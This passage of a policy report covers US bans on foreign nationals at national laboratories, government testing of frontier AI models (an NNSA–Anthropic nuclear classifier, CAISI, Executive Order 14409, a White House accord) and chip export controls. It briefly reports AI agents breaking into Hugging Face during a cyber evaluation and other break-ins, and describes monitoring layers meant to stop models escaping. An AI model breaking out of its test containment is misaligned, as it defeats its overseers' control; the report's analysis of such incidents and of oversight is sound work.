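### The ban at the weapons laboratories

Congress eventually passed such a ban for Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025. Since 15 April 2025, the law has barred citizens and "agents" of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from any non-public area that directly supports the NNSA's work. The current text, *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* in the U.S. Code, also covers nuclear weapons factories and sites that support the navy's reactors.

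The energy secretary can waive the ban for one person at a time, but must certify the following to Congress at least 30 days before the person enters:

- Letting the person in is in the national security interests of the United States.
- Nobody will reveal classified or restricted data to them.
- DOE has consulted other agencies about how to reduce the risks.
- The background review found no previously unreported tie to military or intelligence organisations linked to any of the four countries.

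The law still lets DOE admit permanent residents, international nuclear inspectors and participants in certain talks on weapons proliferation. It does not cover parts of a site where no NNSA work takes place. NNSA and other research share some buildings, such as Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for weapons and fusion experiments. According to *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024), a statement that accompanied the bill allows DOE to divide these buildings into restricted and unrestricted areas.

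For the battery scientist, the choice of laboratory and a green card would therefore matter more than the subject of her research.

| Applicant | Argonne, unclassified AI project | Livermore, non-public NNSA area |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen without a green card | Can join if the laboratory approves her after vetting | Cannot enter without a waiver |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Can join if the laboratory approves her | The ban does not stop DOE from admitting her, but it can still refuse |
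| US citizen born in China | Can join through ordinary hiring | The ban does not stop DOE from admitting her, but classified work requires a clearance |

The Biden administration objected to an early version of the ban in June 2024, arguing that DOE already screened visitors for threats, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the next year's defence law contained new restrictions on people from the same four countries. Notes in the U.S. Code show that similar provisions already existed and that Congress had moved them within the code.

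### Should the ban cover all 17 laboratories?

The other 14 laboratories had no equivalent ban as of early December 2026. In 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed one for all of them, with waivers and an exemption for permanent residents, as AIP reported. Congress rejected that version and updated DOE's screening of foreign visitors instead.

Senator Tom Cotton tried again in March 2025 with the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, and Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version in August 2026. The bill would restrict access to every national laboratory for citizens of the four countries and Cuba, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). Waivers would be easier to get than under existing law. The energy secretary would consult counterintelligence officials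 and certify that the benefits of admitting someone outweighed the risks (U.S. Senate, 2025). The secretary would notify Congress within 30 days after granting a waiver, whereas existing law requires notice at least 30 days before the person enters.

Paul Dabbar, who ran DOE's science programmes in Trump's first term, had recommended a similar default ban to the Senate, the South China Morning Post reported. He argued that DOE's rules left too much to the discretion of career officials and laboratory employees, according to MeriTalk. That discretion lets a laboratory treat a battery project differently from work on weapons materials, but it can also lead two laboratories to reach opposite decisions about the same person.

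The risk that Beijing will pressure a scientist after she has been vetted is a stronger argument for a ban than the weakness of background checks. In January 2026 eleven senators wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright that Chinese law obliges citizens to help their country's intelligence services, and that Beijing puts pressure on people abroad. They concluded that vetting alone could not be enough, according to the Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. A scientist may be honest when DOE checks her and come under pressure two years later, perhaps through her parents, which no records search can predict.

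But this argument also applies to Chinese citizens with green cards, whom the existing law exempts. They have the same legal duty to Beijing, and many have family in China. Congress seems to have accepted some of that risk to keep people who have settled in the United States, so the disagreement is partly about how much risk to take to employ useful scientists.

Other bills would attach conditions to laboratory funding. In 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved one that would deny intelligence funds to laboratories that do not restrict access by people from designated countries, according to ExecutiveGov. A laboratory could in theory refuse the money and keep its foreign staff. Supporters had little time to pass these proposals before control of Congress changed in January 2027. The 2027 NDAA, the bill most likely to carry any of them, was still unresolved in mid-November, according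 to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### What House investigators counted

The most detailed criticism of DOE's record is the House Select Committee on China's *Containment Breach* (2025), a joint investigation with the House Intelligence Committee. Investigators found about 4,350 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged DOE funding or support and involved a Chinese institution. These papers were linked to more than 730 DOE awards and contracts. About 2,200 of the papers involved what the committee calls China's "defense research and industrial base".

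That category includes the Chinese military, state-owned arms companies, the "Seven Sons of National Defense" (a group of universities with close military ties) and any university that China's defence science agency helps to administer. A chemist at such a university would count even if her department did no military work. Some papers involved the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, but the total of 2,200 does not separate these from the rest.

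DOE's role also varied from paper to paper. Many papers cite the contract under which a company or university runs a whole laboratory. Such a contract may be worth billions of dollars and cover all the laboratory's expenses, including salaries and electricity. The House Select Committee on China complains that citing it hides how much support each project received. This also makes the committee's own total harder to interpret, since it could include a paper because one author spent a few days at an X-ray source. Some of the awards predate the period investigators studied, so papers citing them reflect decisions DOE made years earlier, under older rules.

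Co-authorship is good evidence that scientists worked together, but it does not show that an American gave away a secret or that DOE paid the Chinese partner. The Chinese military can usually read the finished paper whoever wrote it. Collaborators also learn what papers leave out, such as which methods failed and how to set up a difficult experiment, and they may gain access to equipment. California Insider's *Energy Department Funded Chinese Defense, Quantum Research, Lawmakers Find* describes a 2023 machine-learning paper by researchers from Princeton, ByteDance, China's National University of Defense Technology and elsewhere, who used computers at several American institutions.

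The committee's case studies are more worrying than its totals. One American professor, who had worked on many DOE projects, spent 12 years in a research partnership with a Chinese institution. A document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering credits the partnership with helping China develop materials for advanced weapons, and other Chinese sources link his nitrogen research to more powerful explosives. Chinese institutions have reasons to exaggerate their achievements to their government, and the committee calls the contribution likely, not proven. Still, DOE should have wanted to know about those claims long before Congress found them.

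Several of the committee's criticisms are valid whether or not the papers did any harm, and DOE could fix the problems without banning anyone. DOE set up its research security office only in 2023, and the committee found that the office lacked full access to the department's own grant data and had too few analysts who could read Chinese. DOE also did not monitor grants after awarding them, even when it had imposed conditions to reduce a risk. Scientists often find new collaborators during a project, so a check at the start will miss some of them.

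### Replies from DOE and from scientists

Most accounts of DOE's defence of its Chinese researchers come from its critics. The committee says several executives told it, in effect, that Chinese scientists would see how advanced the laboratories were, go home and persuade their colleagues to give up competing. The committee called this "stunningly naïve". The argument is weak, but this is an opponent's paraphrase and may be unfair to the executives. They could have made a better case by describing what the scientists contributed.

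University groups have responded in more detail, mainly to the SAFE Research Act, a bill that the committee printed in an appendix to its findings. It would have cut off federal research support for people who were collaborating with "foreign adversaries" or had done so in the previous five years, so a scientist could have lost funding over work that was legal at the time. Even taking part in a conference could have counted as collaboration, according to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025). The House put the bill in its version of the 2026 NDAA, but the final law left it out.

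AAU, an association of leading American research universities, said that existing disclosure rules and risk reviews were working and that the bill would add a second, conflicting system. The committee's evidence on DOE makes it hard to fully accept that the existing system works, since disclosures achieve little if nobody checks them after an award. The complaint about duplication is more convincing, because a scientist with grants from DOE, the Pentagon and the NSF already has to follow different rules for each.

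In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, argues that taxpayers should not pay for research with institutions in China's defence base. He cites Pentagon-funded stealth research at Duke University that reportedly helped China build a fighter aircraft. A rule about institutions fits that concern much better than a rule about citizenship, because it would end a joint project with a Chinese weapons laboratory without affecting the battery scientist at Argonne.

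Beijing also objects to rules on institutions. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry said that Pentagon limits on work with dozens of Chinese universities would weaken American science, according to The Straits Times' *China says US should stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions*. The ministry has an interest in keeping access to American research, but its prediction could still be right.

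### What the laboratories could lose

A ban at all 17 laboratories would affect thousands of people. In fiscal year 2025, Chinese citizens made about 1,900 short visits to the laboratories and held about 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 jobs there, according to DOE figures in EIN Presswire's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, which reproduces a letter from two senators. They also used the laboratories' shared instruments more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. Adding these numbers would overstate how many people were involved, because the categories may overlap and one person can use an instrument many times. The House committee, perhaps counting differently, put the number of Chinese researchers and contractors at nearly 2,000.

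DOE would struggle to replace many of these people quickly with Americans. Foreign-born scientists, including naturalized citizens, made up about 43% of the doctorate-level science and engineering workforce in 2021, according to the NSF, and the share was higher in computing. AI companies recruit from the same pool and usually pay much better. Unusual instruments and the freedom to publish attract some researchers to the laboratories, but they don't help recruit candidates who are denied access to the sites.

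Restrictions can also drive away people they do not cover. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted after the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage and undisclosed ties to China. About 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving would not necessarily go. But many respondents were US citizens or permanent residents, whom a ban based on citizenship at the laboratories would not formally affect.

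There is some evidence of an effect on research itself. The National Institutes of Health began investigating its grantees' foreign ties in 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia et al., 2024) compared American life scientists who had previously worked with Chinese co-authors with those who had worked with co-authors in other countries. The first group's work became less influential, as measured by citations. Biomedical research differs from AI and nuclear physics, so this result cannot predict how a ban would affect DOE's research. Citations also do not show whether the investigations prevented any theft.

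Most Chinese scientists who earn doctorates in the United States have stayed for at least five years, according to NSF estimates, though both sides tend to assume that they go home. A ban would therefore remove many people who were likely to spend their careers in the country, and some would take their skills to China instead. Supporters of a ban can reply that one well-placed spy might do more damage than hundreds of honest researchers could make up for, at least in a field close to weapons.

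The weapons laboratories could provide better evidence. They have had a ban since April 2025 and most of the other laboratories have not, so DOE could compare how vacancies, the quality of applicants and research output changed in the two groups after that date. It would have to allow for the weapons laboratories' smaller share of foreign staff before the ban. Until someone does this, a ban at all 17 laboratories looks too broad for the evidence. Limits on work with Chinese defence institutions, and checks that continue after a project starts, address the best-documented problems and lose far less talent.

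### When the datasets are joined

The Genesis platform makes these decisions harder because it brings together data that used to be stored separately. Measurements of a metal alloy may be harmless on their own, but combined with purchasing records and notes on how a workshop shaped the metal, they might reveal how engineers make a weapon part. Classification officials have long known that a collection can be secret even when none of its pieces is, but finding the pieces used to take time and expertise. An AI agent that can search hundreds of datasets might find them much faster, possibly while working on an innocent question.

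DOE can block a user from opening a sensitive file, but a model trained on that file may still reproduce parts of it in an answer. DOE would have to restrict the model as tightly as its most sensitive training data, or leave that data out and accept a less capable model. Sharing one model between weapons scientists and university students would be particularly difficult.

The platform also weakens rules that depend on physical entry. The ban at the weapons laboratories governs whom DOE may "admit" to a facility, but a Genesis user can sign in from a university campus. Other rules, including export controls, still apply to what that user sees. The *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (GATE Act) would cover people who seek access to a laboratory's "information, or technology" as well as its premises, according to the bill text from Rep. Pat Harrigan's office. It could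 therefore affect Chinese graduate students on the many university-led Genesis teams, even if they never visited a laboratory.

Trump's order required DOE's plan for adding data to the platform to include cybersecurity measures matched to the risks. It also requires outside partners to follow the rules on classified information, privacy and export controls. FedScoop reported that Darío Gil's teams were considering counterintelligence as well as hacking. The order sets no citizenship rule for the whole platform, so DOE has to decide which users may see which data.

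The safest design would give each user access only to the datasets a project needs, record what their agents search for, and test whether a model reveals restricted material before more people can use it. Each measure would slow research a little, and restricting access to datasets would also make it harder for AI to find the unexpected connections between fields that DOE hopes for. The measures would also protect against an American employee who misuses the system, as Lee did at Los Alamos, and against a hacker who steals an employee's password.

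## Who tests frontier models for the US government?

Three parts of the US government test frontier models, and companies mostly cooperate by choice. The NNSA and its laboratories check whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tests models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) has been responsible for deciding which models are good enough at hacking to need early government attention.

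### Nuclear weapons questions

AI companies need the NNSA for these tests because almost none of their staff are legally allowed to know whether an answer about warhead design is right. Right answers could reveal secrets, so testers have to tell them apart from wrong ones, which may only waste a would-be bomb-maker's time.

The NNSA began assessing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. That October, President Biden called on DOE and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA staff tried for a year to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. Anthropic's account does not describe what they found.

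The NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. The NNSA supplied a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about reactors, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a security classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it.

Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used NNSA examples to generate artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless (more than 300 in total, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and they repeated the process to make the classifier more accurate.

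The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were right. Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, so if there were close to 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would flag none of 80 almost half the time. In real use, where harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones, the same error rate would make most of the alarms false.

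The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gives no error rates for real traffic, so the evidence supports using the classifier as a first filter, with further checks before anyone treats a user as dangerous.

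Anthropic planned to share the method with other companies through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But a classifier only works where a company controls the conversation, and someone running an open-weight model on their own hardware can leave it out. For those models, NNSA staff would have to test what information the model can provide before its developer releases it. It is unclear whether the partnership continued after the government banned Anthropic's technology in early 2026.

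The laboratories also test AI that energy companies might install. Sandia is evaluating AI systems in simulations of critical energy infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*. The worry is that new software could give attackers another way into the network.

### CAISSI

CAISI began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and later renegotiated those agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

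Developers sometimes give the centre a version of a model with weaker safeguards, as SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* explains. Testers can then measure what the model can do, including things it would normally refuse. Within days of the May announcement, the page about the new agreements disappeared from the government's website. Officials did not immediately explain why, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

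CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). DOE's first-year grants for the Genesis Mission total more than 40 times CAISSI's annual budget.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns lasted only days in April 2026. The White House had him removed after realising he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run DOE's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July. A department official said the appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology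 (NIST), took over as acting director. The centre still had no permanent leader in early November.

During the summer, the centre stopped publishing its evaluations, which had included reports on Chinese models. Members of Congress began asking why in August. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the halt to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House. That would fit the administration's preference for classified tests, but an investment website is a weak source for the claim.

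Cairncross has gained influence over the centre in other ways. In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a news website, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office.

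The new arrangement might help CAISSI get more money and attention. In July the White House had left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. But the arrangement also makes it easier for political officials to soften awkward findings, and outsiders are unlikely to notice while the centre publishes no reports.

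More money would not solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that nobody has a standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. A test that only checks whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake made along the way. Testers have to examine every step, which becomes very slow when an agent takes hundreds.

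### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after abandoning a signing planned for May. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), creates a voluntary review of how well AI models can hack.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of cyber ability, in consultation with White House officials and NIST.
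2. They set a threshold for calling something a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, CISA and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids.

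Under the order, this period lasts at most 30 days and comes before trusted partners receive the model. News reports often describe it as a 30-day review before public release, but a company might wait much longer before selling the model to everyone else.

The order does not authorise officials to require a licence or permission before a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers don't take part, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short. The order also relies on existing budgets. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models could also make the government's systems a better target for hackers.

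Companies may still feel pressure to take part. In June the government blocked two of Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks over security concerns, NDTV reported. Anthropic's competitors could reasonably conclude that offering early access is safer than refusing it.

DOE has no named role in this review, although the agencies in charge may coordinate with others and could ask the laboratories for help. Three days after the order, Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which told the energy secretary and defence and intelligence officials to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI. That work could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. The memorandum does not give DOE a role in deciding which models count as covered.

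The narrow focus on hacking also leaves out the laboratories' main strength, their expertise in nuclear and chemical weapons. A model could know a great deal about these weapons and still fall below the order's threshold because it is bad at hacking.

### The unpublished framework

In early August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but it would not release the text. The tests and thresholds are classified, but Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not.

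Officials briefed companies on the framework on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Google among the companies taking part. Attending a briefing does not commit a company to handing over any particular model.

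People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026). The framework does not clearly define either condition. "National security risks" could include nuclear and biological weapons, which the order's cyber tests do not cover, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials read it that broadly.

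The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company that finds a problem in a closed model can restrict or withdraw it, but it cannot recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. The best open-weight models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones, and the omission is less urgent while that remains true.

A month later, on 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still did not know how to start a review, who would see their models or which models were covered. One source said the government's definition amounted to "you know what I mean". The framework also had no standard for reporting incidents to the public, while the European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September,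 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Keeping the criteria secret makes this worse, because a company that was not at the briefing cannot prepare for them.

A review shortly before release also comes too late to prevent accidents during development. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). The weakness was in how OpenAI contained its own tests.

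### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After reports of several such break-ins, Trump asked the industry to police itself. On 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and tries to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks whether those controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator does the same. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure problems get fixed.

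The Accord covers more of a model's life than the June order, and more kinds of danger, including biological and chemical ones. But the government does none of the checking. The Accord sets no common testing method and names no government-appointed auditor. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. An evaluator that wants to keep its access therefore has a reason to go easy on a company. By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises.

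Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the signing. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), a sympathetic account that prints the announcement. None of the four comes from DOE or the Commerce Department, which do much of the government's testing.

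The Force will review how agencies find out about AI break-ins and other failures, but it does not test models itself. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and recommend how far the government should oversee the technology. Its leaders are also supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

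Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that choosing officials like Clayton and Michael turns AI safety into a matter of national security and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's inclusion in the group partly addresses this concern, because the Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection law. Clayton has said that being first in AI will make its risks easier to handle, so his report is unlikely to recommend mandatory tests that would delay American models.

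### Proposals for compulsory and independent tests

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want DOE to run compulsory tests. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a DOE evaluation programme before releasing them. Fines would start at $1 million a day. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

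Their choice of DOE makes sense, since the department already has scientists with security clearances, secure computers and experts in several of the relevant dangers. A compulsory programme would also reach companies that ignore the June order. But to block a product, DOE would need test results that could survive a legal challenge, and Kapoor's flight example suggests that testers are far from producing such results for AI agents.

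The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a smaller change, in which the Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres belong to the same legal category as the national laboratories but work mainly for the Defense Department. The paper objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. Under the proposal, cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the qualifications for trusted partners.

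The centres do not depend on money from AI companies, which gives them an advantage over the auditors in the Accord. But they do depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They could probably catch a technical error in the NSA's tests but might hesitate to challenge a decision that senior defence officials care about.

| Approach | Who does the testing | Can a company refuse? | Main weakness |
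|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | Yes | Tests only hacking ability, against secret criteria |
| White House Accord | The company and an outside auditor | Yes | No common method or government check |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | DOE | No | DOE also promotes AI |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | Agencies, with research centres as assessors | Yes | The centres depend on the Pentagon |

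Other bills overlap with these. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of certain models before release, and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes security testing. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to make the Commerce Department's testing centre a permanent part of NIST. Doing so by law would make it harder for an administration to shut the centre down or move its work into the White House.

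### How much has to stay secret?

Officials have good reasons to keep test questions and detailed reports secret. Developers can train a model, even by accident, on questions they have seen, and its score is then a poor measure of its real ability. Criminals might also learn from a detailed report which model to use or how to get past its safeguards. Companies would be less willing to share unreleased models if they thought their trade secrets might leak.

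But testers can protect the questions and still publish a lot. For example, Scale AI developed a chemistry test called DualChem with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm, and Scale keeps the questions away from models. Scale still reported that about 30 models were typically right half the time, and the best about 67%. It also found that models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Developers can use that finding to improve their safeguards, and publishing it does not reveal how to make a poison.

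Anthropic published the NNSA classifier's accuracy too, even though the classifier deals with nuclear weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes estimates of how fast models are getting better at hacking. If those results are safe to publish, the US government could surely release an unclassified framework.

The case for publishing the rules is strong because secrecy hides mistakes as well as sensitive methods. If the NSA set its threshold too high, the public might find out only after a model below it had helped someone attack a hospital. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to regulating such important technology through secret, voluntary rules. American allies also don't know how the process works, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under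 wraps* (2026).

The White House could publish the framework, a plain description of which models it covers, and a list of the models that agencies have tested. It could also publish general results once companies had fixed any serious flaws. The test questions and the details of successful attacks would stay classified. This would pose little security risk and make it much harder for officials to hide a bad result.

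### Can DOE promote AI and judge it?

Congress faced a similar problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the national laboratories and both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that the commission was too close to the industry, and in 1974 Congress split it up. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety regulation, and the laboratories later became part of DOE.

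The Department of Energy (DOE) now promotes AI almost as eagerly as the commission promoted reactors. It presents Genesis as a way to secure American technological leadership, and Darío Gil, who directs the mission, needs successes to persuade Congress to fund it. AI companies have pledged computing time and free access to their models. If a DOE office failed a partner's best model in testing, it would damage the department's own flagship programme.

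Other agencies also have conflicts of interest. NIST joined Genesis in August through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, according to NIST (2026). The NSA spies on foreign networks, so it may want models to have the hacking skills it is supposed to treat as a danger. NSPM-11 also directs security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

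DOE's conflict of interest matters much less when the department tests a model than when it decides whether a company may release one. NNSA scientists have little reason to overlook an answer that reveals a weapons secret, because protecting those secrets is their job. No other civilian agency could easily replace them, so they should keep testing models for nuclear risks. But DOE stands to gain from approving a partner's model for release or for use in a Genesis laboratory, so another body should make those decisions and publish its reasons. Hawley and Blumenthal could keep DOE's testers in their bill and give a separate regulator the power to block a release.

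## What do US chip export controls restrict, and why do they keep changing?

Chip export controls are the most forceful and least settled tool the US government uses in its competition with China over AI. Anyone who knowingly ships an advanced AI chip to China without a licence can go to prison, whereas an AI company can decline to have its model tested. Since October 2022, officials have tightened the chip rules several times, loosened them for particular chips, and announced a worldwide system that they never enforced. In November 2026, they extended the rules to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

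Many of these changes closed gaps that buyers or chipmakers had found. Others came from a disagreement among officials about what the controls are for. Some want to keep American chips out of China, while others want Chinese companies to stay dependent on them, and each group has written the rules at different times.

### Licences and country groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the items it controls and the destinations that need a licence, then decides each application. It rarely bans an export outright. Under a "presumption of denial", reviewers refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it, while under "case-by-case" review they weigh each sale on its merits. BIS can therefore open a market by changing how it reviews applications, even if every chip stays on the control list.

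The rules sort countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains. The chip rules treat Macau the same way and count Hong Kong as part of China. Since 2023 they have also depended on where a buyer is headquartered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Tokyo needs the same kind of licence as its parent in Shanghai.

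BIS can change these rules quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and consult the public first, and the BIS rule on Nvidia's H200 chip took effect the day it was published. This helps BIS close loopholes before buyers rush to exploit them, but it also lets an administration quickly reverse its predecessor's policy or its own.

### How BIS measures a chip

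BIS needs a measure of power that works for any company's chip. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which it calculates from the manufacturer's own figures:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A chip that is training or running an AI model mostly performs multiply-accumulate operations, in which it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula counts each of these as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score for both.

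Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 495 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. Exporting a data-centre chip to China generally requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and some weaker chips also need one if they pack a lot of computing power into a small area.

The November 2026 rule uses the same measure for whole data centres and sets a limit of 12,000,000 TPP on what they can provide to Chinese companies without a licence. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, has a TPP of 36,000, so 334 exceed it. The National Law Review (2026) gives approximate figures for other hardware.

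| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit is low by industry standards. A cluster of 758 H100s draws about one megawatt, while the largest AI data centre draws more than 900 megawatts.

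TPP doesn't measure memory, as the first row of the table shows. The H200 has the same score as the H100 although it has more memory and can read from it faster. When a chatbot writes an answer, its chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so the H200 is better for that job. Nvidia has made good use of this gap.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 controls covered advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and certain equipment for making chips. BIS said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Whether a chip was restricted originally depended on both its computing power and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were about as powerful as the restricted models but exchanged data more slowly. Chinese companies could buy them legally for about a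 year.

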